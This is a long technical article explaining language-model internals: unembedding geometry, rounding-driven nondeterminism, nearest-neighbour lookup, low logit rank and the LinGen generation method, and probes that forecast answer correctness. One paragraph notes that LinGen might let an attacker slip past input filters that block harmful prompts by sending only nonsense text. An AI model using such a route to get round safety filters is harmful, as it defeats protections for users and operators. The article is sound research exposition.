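The second formula is an approximation for small changes. The two sums differ only in how they weight each pair of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,304 tokens has about 1.3 billion pairs, nearly all of them pairs of tokens that would make no sense in the context. The logit distance gives each of these pairs as much weight as "cup" and "glass", while the prediction change gives them almost none because it weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, which is close to zero for these pairs.

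### The directions that the unembedding amplifies least

Xu tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. All ten were base models, which had been through only the main phase of training. Xu ran each one on 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens, using 512 to calculate an average final state and the other 1,024 to measure the effect of changes.

Xu changed each state only along the 5% of singular directions with the smallest singular values, which is 205 of the 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Xu replaced the part of the state that lay along these directions with its average. For comparison, Xu also made changes of the same length along random directions. The experiment took one forward pass per document, since testing a changed state requires only the unembedding.

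In every model, the changes along the smallest singular directions moved the logits less than random changes did, but changed the prediction several times as much on average (3.5 times in Qwen3-8B and 4.1 times in Qwen3-1.7B). They replaced the most likely token in 25% to 48% of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes.

The averages hide a wide spread. The prediction change was larger than for random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents. Xu also measured how much each change increased the error on the token that actually came next. In the median document, the increase was about the same as for random changes or slightly smaller. The tenth of documents with the largest excess accounted for 63% to 115% of the total. (It can be above 100% because the excess was negative in many other documents.)

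The affected documents are mostly those where the two most likely tokens differ along the smallest singular directions. Xu subtracted one token's output vector from the other's and measured how much of the difference's squared length lay along these directions. A random 5% of directions would contain 5% of it on average, but the smallest singular directions usually contained several times as much. Most of this excess is not specific to the context, since pairs of common tokens differ along these directions far more than random pairs do. The share for the two most likely tokens was 1.3 to 1.6 times the share for pairs of common tokens.

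Two further tests support this explanation. When Xu divided all logits by 8 before the softmax, which spreads the probability over many tokens, the changes had only 0.09 to 0.30 times the effect of random ones. Xu also replaced the part of the state along the smallest singular directions with the same part from a different document, whose most likely token was the second most likely in the original. That token became the prediction in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with 22% to 40% when Xu replaced random parts of the same length.

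However, the changes do more than swap the top two tokens. In eight of the ten models, when the top token changed, the second-ranked token replaced it less often than it did after random changes. Much of the extra effect came from probability moving between the top two tokens and all the others.

The result matters for compression, because a common way to shrink a matrix is to discard its smallest singular directions. Xu found that removing 20% of the unembedding's directions in this way raised the error by 0.11 to 1.24 more than removing random directions did. Choosing directions by their expected effect on the prediction raised the error by 0.07 to 0.28 less than random removal. A method that minimises errors in the logits did even better in most models, because it accounts for how much real states vary along each direction. Singular value alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing which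 directions to discard. Retraining the models after compression might have reduced the error, but Xu did not do this.

The largest singular directions still matter. Removing the top 5% increased the error at least as much as removing the bottom 5% in nine of the ten models, because it changed the logits so much.

### How common near ties are

Xu made these changes on purpose, but rounding also changes the final state slightly in every ordinary forward pass. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. If "cup" and "glass" had logits of 20 and 19.98, the computer would store both as 20, and the choice would depend on how the software breaks ties.

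*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) reports exact ties for first place at 0.15% to 6.21% of steps, depending on the model and the text. At the median rate of 1.16%, a 500-token answer would contain about six ties.

Felicio also measured how often larger changes reverse the top token, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The best predictor was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. The share of positions with a new top token was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, so about 4% of top tokens change when the average is 0.04.

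KL divergence is harder to interpret. Doubling the change in every logit doubles the change in the gap between the top two tokens but roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so the number of reversals grows approximately with the square root of the KL divergence. The factor relating the number of reversals to that square root varied fourfold across models and texts, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different numbers of reversals.

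### From one token to a different answer

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" over 1,000 runs with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

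The differences arise because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the result is about 1.008. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1.

A model can answer the same prompt differently depending on the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the results. A common explanation for the variation is that the processors in a graphics chip (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same result. Because the batch size depends on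 how many other people are using the server, someone who knows a model's weights and the prompt may still be unable to predict its exact answer.

Hardware and software can also introduce small changes to the final state. Different GPU models add numbers in different orders and round intermediate results differently (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*). *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) found that switching between two mathematically equivalent ways of computing attention in bfloat16 changed the most likely token on 8.0% of prompts.

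When a small change reverses the prediction, the model reads a different token at the next step, and the two runs have different prompts from then on. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches of varying size. The two versions of an answer usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

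According to *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, rounding error changes the top token exactly when it raises another token's logit, relative to the top token's, by more than the gap between them. TinyLlama gave different answers in bfloat16 and float16, another 16-bit format, to 59 of 100 school maths problems. In 30 of these, the top two logits were exactly tied where the answers split, while the median gap in the other 41 problems was 5.9. The errors in the hidden states were about equally large in both groups, so the size of the rounding error does not determine where the answers split.

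A small gap between the top two logits is a useful warning that a small change to the final state could reverse the prediction, and it can be measured with a single forward pass. *MarginGate* (2026) changed only the batch size and found that steps where the token changed usually had a second candidate close to the top, while stable steps usually did not.

### Effects on accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows how much the results varied in bfloat16 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer.

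| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 percentage points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 percentage points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 percentage points | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 percentage points | 119 tokens |

Two runs have more chances to diverge when the answer is long. Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens in reasoning models often have very similar probabilities. In one example, a model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setting, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, which made "have" the top token.

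Accuracy varies widely partly because the test is small, with each problem worth 3.3 percentage points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy was only 1.0 percentage point, although more than 90% of its answers eventually diverged.

A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* reports that Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 problems in one 16-bit format and 28 in the other, but 19 problems changed between right and wrong. In Llama 3.2 3B, which solved 66%, only 2% changed. Answers with different text often get the same result. On a set of programming tasks, only 26.2% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers were identical in both formats, but the pass-or-fail result was the same in 97.6% of cases. Predicting whether a model will solve a task can therefore be much easier than predicting its exact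 words.

### Making answers repeatable

32-bit arithmetic makes rounding errors so small that they rarely reverse a token. With it, each of the four models had the same accuracy and answer length on AIME in all 12 settings. On the larger set of maths problems, 2.2% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still diverged. 32-bit arithmetic roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16, so Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

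Using higher precision only at near ties takes less computation. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, recalculating the logits in 32 bits whenever the top two were less than 0.001 apart raised the share of identical TinyLlama answers from 41% to 63%. Doing so at every step raised it only to 60%, because it also changed the logits at steps where the two formats had already agreed. The method can't help when the final states have already drifted too far apart, and the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 and above.

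Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the order of addition by writing versions of the main operations that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 short answers rose from 26 to 42 seconds. The serving program vLLM now offers this as an option, which its *Batch Invariance* page describes as still in beta.

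The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Switching to a fixed order of addition slowed the whole batch from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their system generates text at full speed, rechecks it in blocks using a fixed order, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back. According to *CoRun* (2026), this works well when few requests need repeatable answers, but when all of them do, it is slower than using a fixed order for every request.

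Using the same order of addition for every batch size does not remove the differences between GPUs. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) ran the same small model with software that does this on two types of GPU and got different tokens in about 58% of calls, although accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition for all GPUs and used only basic 32-bit operations that every chip must round the same way. Their matrix multiplications gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. The guarantee does not yet cover attention or normalisation, which could still differ between chips.

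## Predicting the output for one prompt from the outputs for others

A model normally turns its final hidden state into a prediction by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. Someone who has already run the model on a lot of text could also find states from that text that are close to the new one and check which tokens followed them. This only works if nearby states tend to precede the same tokens.

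### Looking up similar states

*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) combined the two methods in a system called kNN-LM (kNN stands for "k nearest neighbours"). Its motivating example is that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" have nearly the same continuations. Any English speaker can tell this without knowing what Dickens wrote, so learning which texts are alike may be easier than predicting the next word.

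They ran a trained model once over a collection of text and stored the hidden state at each position, together with the token that followed. To predict the next token of a new text, they ran the model on it and found the 1,024 stored states closest to the new one. Each of these neighbours votes for the token that followed it, with a weight of e^(−d), where d is the squared Euclidean distance. The system then mixes the votes with the model's own probabilities:

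p(token) = λ × (the token's share of the votes) + (1 − λ) × (the model's probability)

In the toy model, the state (2, 0.9) gives "cup" a probability of 0.50 and "glass" 0.49. Suppose the search returns three neighbours:

| Stored state | Squared distance | Vote | Token that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0.9) | 0.25 | 0.78 | glass |
| (2, 1.9) | 1.00 | 0.37 | glass |
| (1, 0.4) | 1.25 | 0.29 | cup |

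"Glass" gets 80% of the neighbours' votes and "cup" gets 20%. With λ = 0.25, the value that worked best on Wikipedia text, the final probabilities are 0.57 for "glass" and 0.43 for "cup", so the neighbours change the prediction from "cup" to "glass".

On WikiText-103, a collection of 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, the lookup reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the store held only the model's own training text. A larger store helped more. With a store of three billion tokens, the perplexity of a model trained on 100 million tokens fell from 19.59 to 13.73, which is lower than the 15.17 of a model trained on all three billion.

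The lookup can't replace the model, though. A token that followed none of the neighbours gets a probability of zero, so the votes alone have an infinite perplexity, as Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) point out in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*. The method also saves no computation, because the model still has to process the new text to produce the state used in the search.

### Why the neighbours help

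In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) found that GPT2-XL's gain from the store came from common tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues had thought that the store helped mainly with rare patterns such as names and facts, which may be hard for a model to memorise in its weights. But tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in a store of 117 million got a lower probability from the neighbours than from the model. The states that come before a rare token are thinly scattered among states that come before other tokens, and most searches for a rare token didn't find it. The lookup reduced perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74 on the standard test text, but only from 17.30 to 15.68 on text chosen to contain more rare tokens.

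More than half of kNN-LM's original gain may not depend on neighbours. kNN-LM searches with the vector that enters the last layer's MLP, not the final hidden state. In a comparison by Khandelwal and colleagues, searching with this vector reduced perplexity from 17.96 to 16.06, while searching with the final hidden state reduced it only to 17.07. Xu and colleagues removed the store and trained a second unembedding to predict the next token from the earlier vector. Mixing its predictions with the model's own gave about 55% of the gain. They also found that a fast, approximate search worked better than an exact one, which is hard to explain if the gain depends on the precise distances between states.

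*On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training* (2023) rules out another possible explanation, that the hidden state is too small for the unembedding to express the better predictions. The last layer could reproduce the probabilities from kNN-LM with an average KL divergence below 0.1, so the model could have made these predictions but had not learned to. The paper's tentative explanation is that models generalise poorly from training texts that contain more detail than the prediction needs.

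### Better predictions and more distant states

Neighbours are only useful if other states are further away. Li, Livescu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, measured how widely a model spreads its states:

dispersion = average over all pairs of texts of (1 − cosine similarity of their states)

Researchers ran models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families on 100,000 passages from each collection of text and sorted the passages by perplexity. The final states of passages that a model predicted well were further apart than those of passages it predicted badly. Models whose states were further apart also tended to have lower perplexity.

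Two prompts can become less similar as a model improves, even if they have the same next ten tokens. The researchers picked 500 ten-token phrases that each appear at least 100 times in WikiText-103 and collected 100 passages leading up to each phrase. As a Llama 3.2 model with a billion weights trained, even passages that led up to the same phrase moved further apart.

This makes a cosine similarity hard to interpret on its own. The table shows the average similarity between random Wikipedia passages in three models, calculated from the dispersions that Li and colleagues report.

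| Model | Before the last MLP | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.20 | 0.32 |

A similarity of 0.7 between the final states of two prompts is lower than the similarity between two random passages in GPT-2 Small, but much higher than that between two random passages in GPT-2 Large. A similarity is therefore informative only when compared with those for other prompts in the same model and at the same layer. kNN-LM makes this kind of comparison by ranking stored states by distance. The table also fits the finding that the vector before the last MLP works best for lookup, since the states are more spread out there.

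Training a model to spread out its hidden states seems to help a little. When Li and colleagues added a reward for dispersion while training GPT-2 Small, its perplexity on Wikipedia text after 1,000 steps was 108.2 instead of 111.3. Perplexity this high means that training had barely begun, so the benefit might not last.

### Comparing prompts by their outputs

Prompts can also be compared without looking at hidden states at all. Golowich, Liu and Shetty do this in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They call a prompt a history and a piece of text that could follow it a future. They attach each future to each history, run the model on every combination and record the logits for the next token. The results go into a matrix with one row per history. Each row contains one block of logits for every future, with the entries

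entry(history, future, token) = log p(token) − average of log p over all tokens

where p is the model's probability after the history and the future together. Subtracting the average doesn't change any prediction. With enough futures, a row contains everything needed to generate continuations of its history, much like a belief state.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built as weighted sums. If the rank is low, a few outputs for a new prompt are enough to calculate the rest. Suppose a matrix has rank 2, and each column gives the logit of one token after one future:

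| History | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | ? |

Row C must be a weighted sum of rows A and B. Only A contributes to the first column, so its weight is 0.5. Only B contributes to the second, so its weight is 2. The missing entry is therefore 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 4, which we can calculate without running the model on history C with future 3. If the rank were 3, the missing entry could be any number.

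### Why a low rank is surprising

A transformer's design limits the rank of the matrix of logits for a single next token, because every list of logits comes from applying the same unembedding to a hidden state of fixed size. The design does not guarantee this for the larger matrix, because each block in a row comes from a different text with its own final hidden state. The weights that combine other prompts' outputs to predict one prompt's output may work for one future but not for another.

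Golowich and his co-authors illustrate this with a model whose hidden state is effectively a single number. For example, the state could be 1 for history A with future 1 and for history B with future 2, and 0 for the other two combinations. Neither row of the matrix is a multiple of the other, so the matrix has rank 2. With a thousand histories and a thousand futures, the same pattern would give a rank of 1,000, although each prediction would still depend on one number. A low rank must therefore come from what the model has learned.

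The researchers measured the rank for five trained models with 1 to 7 billion weights, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. They cut 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from text such as Wikipedia articles, giving about 100 million pairs. To keep the matrix small enough to store, they recorded only 50 possible next tokens per future, usually the ones to which the model assigned the highest probability after that future alone.

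No real matrix of this kind has an exactly low rank, so the question is how well a low-rank matrix can approximate it. The best approximation of rank r keeps the r largest singular values, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of all the others. In the trained models, the singular values fell roughly as a power law:

singular value number i ≈ C × i^(−α)

If α is above 0.5, a fixed rank achieves the same relative error however large the matrix gets, but below 0.5 the rank has to grow in proportion to the size of the matrix. OLMo-7b had an α of about 0.536, and most of the other trained models were also slightly above 0.5. An untrained OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374.

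*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* also reports the average KL divergence between the original probabilities and those computed from the approximate logits. The divergence fell steadily as the rank increased, and it was about the same for matrices with 16 times fewer entries. The researchers expect this pattern to hold for all plausible histories and futures, which no one could test directly. However, the measured α is only slightly above 0.5 and tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows.

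The text itself may partly explain this. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) found that next-token frequencies in natural text also have a good low-rank approximation, at least in a limited sample.

### Which prompts resemble each other

Histories with similar rows often have related subjects. The closest match for a passage about an airfield in Nigeria was one about a Canadian air base that had become a municipal airport, and the closest match for a passage about a German submarine was one about a German floatplane. Some matches make less sense, such as a passage on airline deregulation and one on a Green party.

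The relationships between histories hardly depend on the choice of futures. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of all the futures into nonsense, the weighted sums that had worked for the real futures still worked approximately. The relationships also carried over from one trained model to another, so they seem to depend more on the texts than on the particular network. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* uses this linear structure to study how a dataset can change a model in ways that can't be seen in any single training example.

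### Writing an answer from unrelated prompts

If a prompt's row is a weighted sum of other rows, the same weights should work for text the model has not yet written. In the example, someone could continue history C by running the model on A and B, adding 0.5 times the logits for A to 2 times the logits for B, and sampling a token from the result. They would then append this token to both A and B and repeat.

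The researchers call this procedure LinGen and tested it on OLMo-1b with 50 prompts from Wikipedia. For each prompt, they found the weights by regression, using 40,000 other histories and 10,000 futures, and generated five continuations of 15 tokens each. In a harder version, they shuffled the tokens of all the histories and futures, so the model's input was only nonsense followed by the tokens generated so far. The table gives the KL divergence between the model's true predictions and those of each method, summed over the 15 tokens.

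| Method | Real histories | Nonsense histories |
|---|---|---|
| LinGen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| LinGen with weights fitted to the next token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1b limited to the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| OLMo-1b from an earlier stage of training | 6.46 | 6.55 |

LinGen's predictions matched the finished model's more closely than an earlier checkpoint of the same model did. The error was about 0.19 per token with real histories and 0.33 with nonsense ones. Weights fitted only to the next token did well on the first token but failed after that, so fitting to longer futures is essential.

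The text generated from the nonsense histories was less fluent but still drew on the prompt. One prompt described a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, and two of the three printed continuations had it broadcasting to Tulsa, also in Oklahoma.

LinGen still requires running the model on the target prompt. To find the weights, the researchers needed the target's own row, which they got by running the model on the target followed by each of the 10,000 futures. Only when generating text did they not give the model the target. They expect that a different, perhaps weaker, model could supply the weights, because the relationships between histories carry over between models, but they left this for future work.

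The procedure also takes much more computation. Each new token requires a prediction for each of the 40,000 histories, so 15 tokens take 600,000 predictions instead of 15. The procedure may matter for security, because some services block harmful prompts with a filter on the input, and an attacker who sent only nonsense might get past it. The researchers raise this possibility but did not test it.

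### What a low rank would guarantee

A model whose matrix had exactly rank d would be equivalent to a simple machine whose state is a list of d numbers. To predict a token, the machine would multiply the state by a matrix and apply softmax. After each token, it would multiply the state by another matrix, which depends only on that token and its position. This resembles the update rule for belief states, except that the belief update also divides by a total, and predicting from a belief state needs no softmax.

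Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, prove that an algorithm can learn a close copy of a model with low logit rank. The number of steps grows polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The copy is close in total variation, measured over whole texts instead of single tokens.

The algorithm must be able to submit any text and receive the logits for the next token. Reading text that the model has written is not enough, even at rank 2. A rank-2 model can write random bits followed by a final bit that usually shows whether a secret subset of the earlier bits contains an odd number of ones. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method can find the subset from such noisy examples.

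The algorithm stores a set of histories for each position in the text, along with some test futures. It represents each new text as a weighted sum of the stored histories and checks the sum against futures sampled from the model. When a check fails, the algorithm adds the future that exposed the error and starts again. Each failure reveals a dimension that the earlier futures had missed, so the number of failures per position is only roughly d. Passing the weights from token to token could make them grow exponentially, so the algorithm instead solves for them at all positions together and limits their size.

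As a demonstration, Golowich and colleagues applied a simplified version of the method to TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The resulting copy had rank 4,000 and wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

The proof also covers models with only approximately low rank, but it requires the approximation error to fall in proportion to 1/d^C, where d is the rank and C is some large constant. In OLMo2-1b, the measured error fell only in proportion to about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times larger, so the guarantee does not yet apply to the models the researchers measured.

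## Forecasting an answer from the state before it is written

Forecasting a single property of an answer takes far less computation than reproducing its text with LinGen. A probe can use the hidden state after the question to estimate whether the answer will be correct, how long it will be, or whether the model will refuse. This takes one forward pass, which the model needs anyway to begin its answer.

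### How to train and score a probe

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used one of the simplest kinds of probe. They ran six models with 7 to 70 billion weights on trivia questions and saved the states at the last token of each question. They then let each model answer with greedy decoding and marked the answers right or wrong. For a given layer, the probe is the difference between two averages:

w = (average state before right answers) − (average state before wrong answers)

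To score a new state h, they measured how far it lies in this direction from the midpoint m of the two averages:

score = (h − m) · w / (length of w)

The dot stands for the dot product. Suppose the averages are (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), with length 5, and m is (2.5, 1). The state (4, 2) gets a score of (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.7, which puts it on the side of the right answers. The final test uses questions that had no influence on w.

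The usual measure of success is AUROC, also written AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher. For example, if three right answers score 1.7, 0.9 and −0.2, and two wrong ones score 0.4 and −1.1, only one of the six pairs is in the wrong order (−0.2 against 0.4), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

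Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is rare. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Speaking up was right at only about 13% of the moments in the data, so a probe that always predicts silence would be correct about 87% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful yes-or-no forecasts, because it measures only how well a probe ranks the answers. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.84 on simple arithmetic. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the cut-off between "right" and "wrong" from the trivia questions, the probe classified only 52% of the arithmetic answers correctly.

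### Later tokens in a single state

The work on belief states showed that training rewards a network for keeping information that matters only for later tokens. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how much information about the coming text a single hidden state contains, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers.

For example, GPT-J completes "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers copied the hidden state at "in" into the same layer while the model processed an unrelated prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about". If the model also continues that prompt with "New York City", the copied state must have carried the information about those words.

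With ordinary prompts, the prediction for the second token ahead ("York" in the example) matched the original 20.8% of the time. Training an artificial prompt to bring out as much information as possible raised this to 48.4%, more than twice the rate of a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs. States from the middle layers worked best.

These figures probably overstate how much a single state reveals. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are likely easier than average. The second run also received the tokens in between, such as "New". A linear map given only the state reached 29.2%.

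### Length and content of the whole answer

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict properties of entire answers from the states after the prompt. They used four base models and four trained to follow instructions, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Property of the answer | Layers where the probe works best |
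|---|---|
| Length in tokens; number of steps in a maths solution | Middle |
| Which of four animals appears in a story; which option the model picks after explaining its reasoning | Later |
| Whether the answer is correct; whether the model judges a statement correctly | All but the first few |

For the models trained to follow instructions, the probe's predicted lengths correlated strongly with the true ones. The probe also did much better than the models' own estimates. Base models' predictions of their own answer lengths had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and the other models' predictions were only slightly better.

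The baseline for predicting the animals, the options and the two kinds of correctness was random guessing, which is easy to beat. For example, a story that opens beside a pond is more likely to feature a frog, and a classifier could learn this from the words alone. Probes trained on one dataset still beat guessing on a second dataset for the same task, but a text classifier might have too.

### Will the answer be right?

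Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with two methods that do not use the model's states. The first was to ask the model how confident it was, from 0 to 100%. The second was a text classifier trained on the same right and wrong labels, using a vector for the question from a separate OpenAI model. The table shows each method's AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, with the probe and the text classifier trained only on trivia.

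| Questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The probe's lead on trivia depends on the text classifier, which in the table is a logistic regression. A stronger classifier built from decision trees reached 0.85 for this model and beat the probe on trivia for all six models. So if the new questions resemble the training questions, the text alone can forecast success at least as well as this simple probe.

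The probe transfers better to new subjects. On birth years, cities and medals, it beat both alternatives in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. It also needs few examples. Training on 160 trivia questions produced a fairly good probe, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on all 48,540.

The signal was weak in early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) recovered some information about the next token after just the first layer at about 20% of positions.

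The probe may mostly measure how familiar the subject is. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" scored low, below most of the questions they got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the probe's direction also represents confidence.

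### Forecasts from another model's states

If a probe only detects that a question is about someone famous, another model's states should predict correctness just as well. To test this, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using either its own states or those of another model that had read the same question. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

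On the full test sets, a model's own states predicted its success little or no better than another model's states did. One reason is that the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A probe on one model's states can therefore forecast another model's success by detecting whether the first will succeed.

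To remove this shortcut, the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now predicted its success slightly better than the best other probe, closing about 5% of the gap between that probe and a perfect AUROC. The advantage appeared from around layers 10 to 15 onwards, which fits the idea that these layers retrieve facts from the model's memory. In maths, a model's own states gave no advantage even on these questions, and on one set of school problems the other models' states usually did better.

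*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with models that judge answers. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama 3 70B's own answers were correct.

Anyone who has a model's results on some questions can forecast much of its success on new ones without running it again. They can instead run a different model, which could be smaller or just a text classifier.

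### Length and difficulty as shortcuts

A probe can also pick up simpler properties of a question, such as its length. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested the small model Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks, and it solved 40% at the first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the task predicted success with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for the number of tokens in the prompt alone.

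Di Cicco then removed the part of each coordinate that prompt length could predict linearly. The probe still reached 0.842, so it doesn't depend mainly on length. However, the tasks ranged from easy to hard, so a classifier given only their text might also recognise the hard ones, and the study included no such baseline. Di Cicco tested only the last eight of the 36 layers, and layer 30 was chosen most often.

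Comparing several answers to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as the reason hidden states predict correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison using states from early in the written reasoning. Across different questions, surface features of the text predicted correctness about as well as the states did. But the states still helped predict which of two answers to the same question would be correct.

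In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tried to use hidden-state probes to find the step at which a model's reasoning had gone wrong. None of their individual probes located it more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning.

### Poor transfer to maths

The trivia probe was barely better than chance on GSM8K, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 in all six models. GSM8K's maths problems take several steps to solve, and the models solved only 11% to 44% of them with the study's prompts. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on GSM8K, its accuracy rose from about 50% to between 65% and 67%. The hidden states therefore contain some information about success in maths, but it lies along a different direction from the one that predicts success in trivia.

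*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found a similar divide using states from written reasoning. Probes trained on one of 25 tasks usually beat guessing on the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC for transfer between logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks was 0.62 to 0.75, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for transfer between arithmetic and the other types.

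### When the state predicts the answer but does not fix it

A good forecast doesn't show that the state causes the answer. The model may reach the predicted answer using other states from the prompt or its own written reasoning. To find out, researchers have to change the state or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did both. They gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a probe predicted the model's final answer from the state at the colon. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The last two columns come from 50 questions per task that the model had answered correctly.

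| Task | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.000 | 75%, 87% | 6% | 78% |
| Social norms | 0.998 | 87%, 86% | 0% | 14% |
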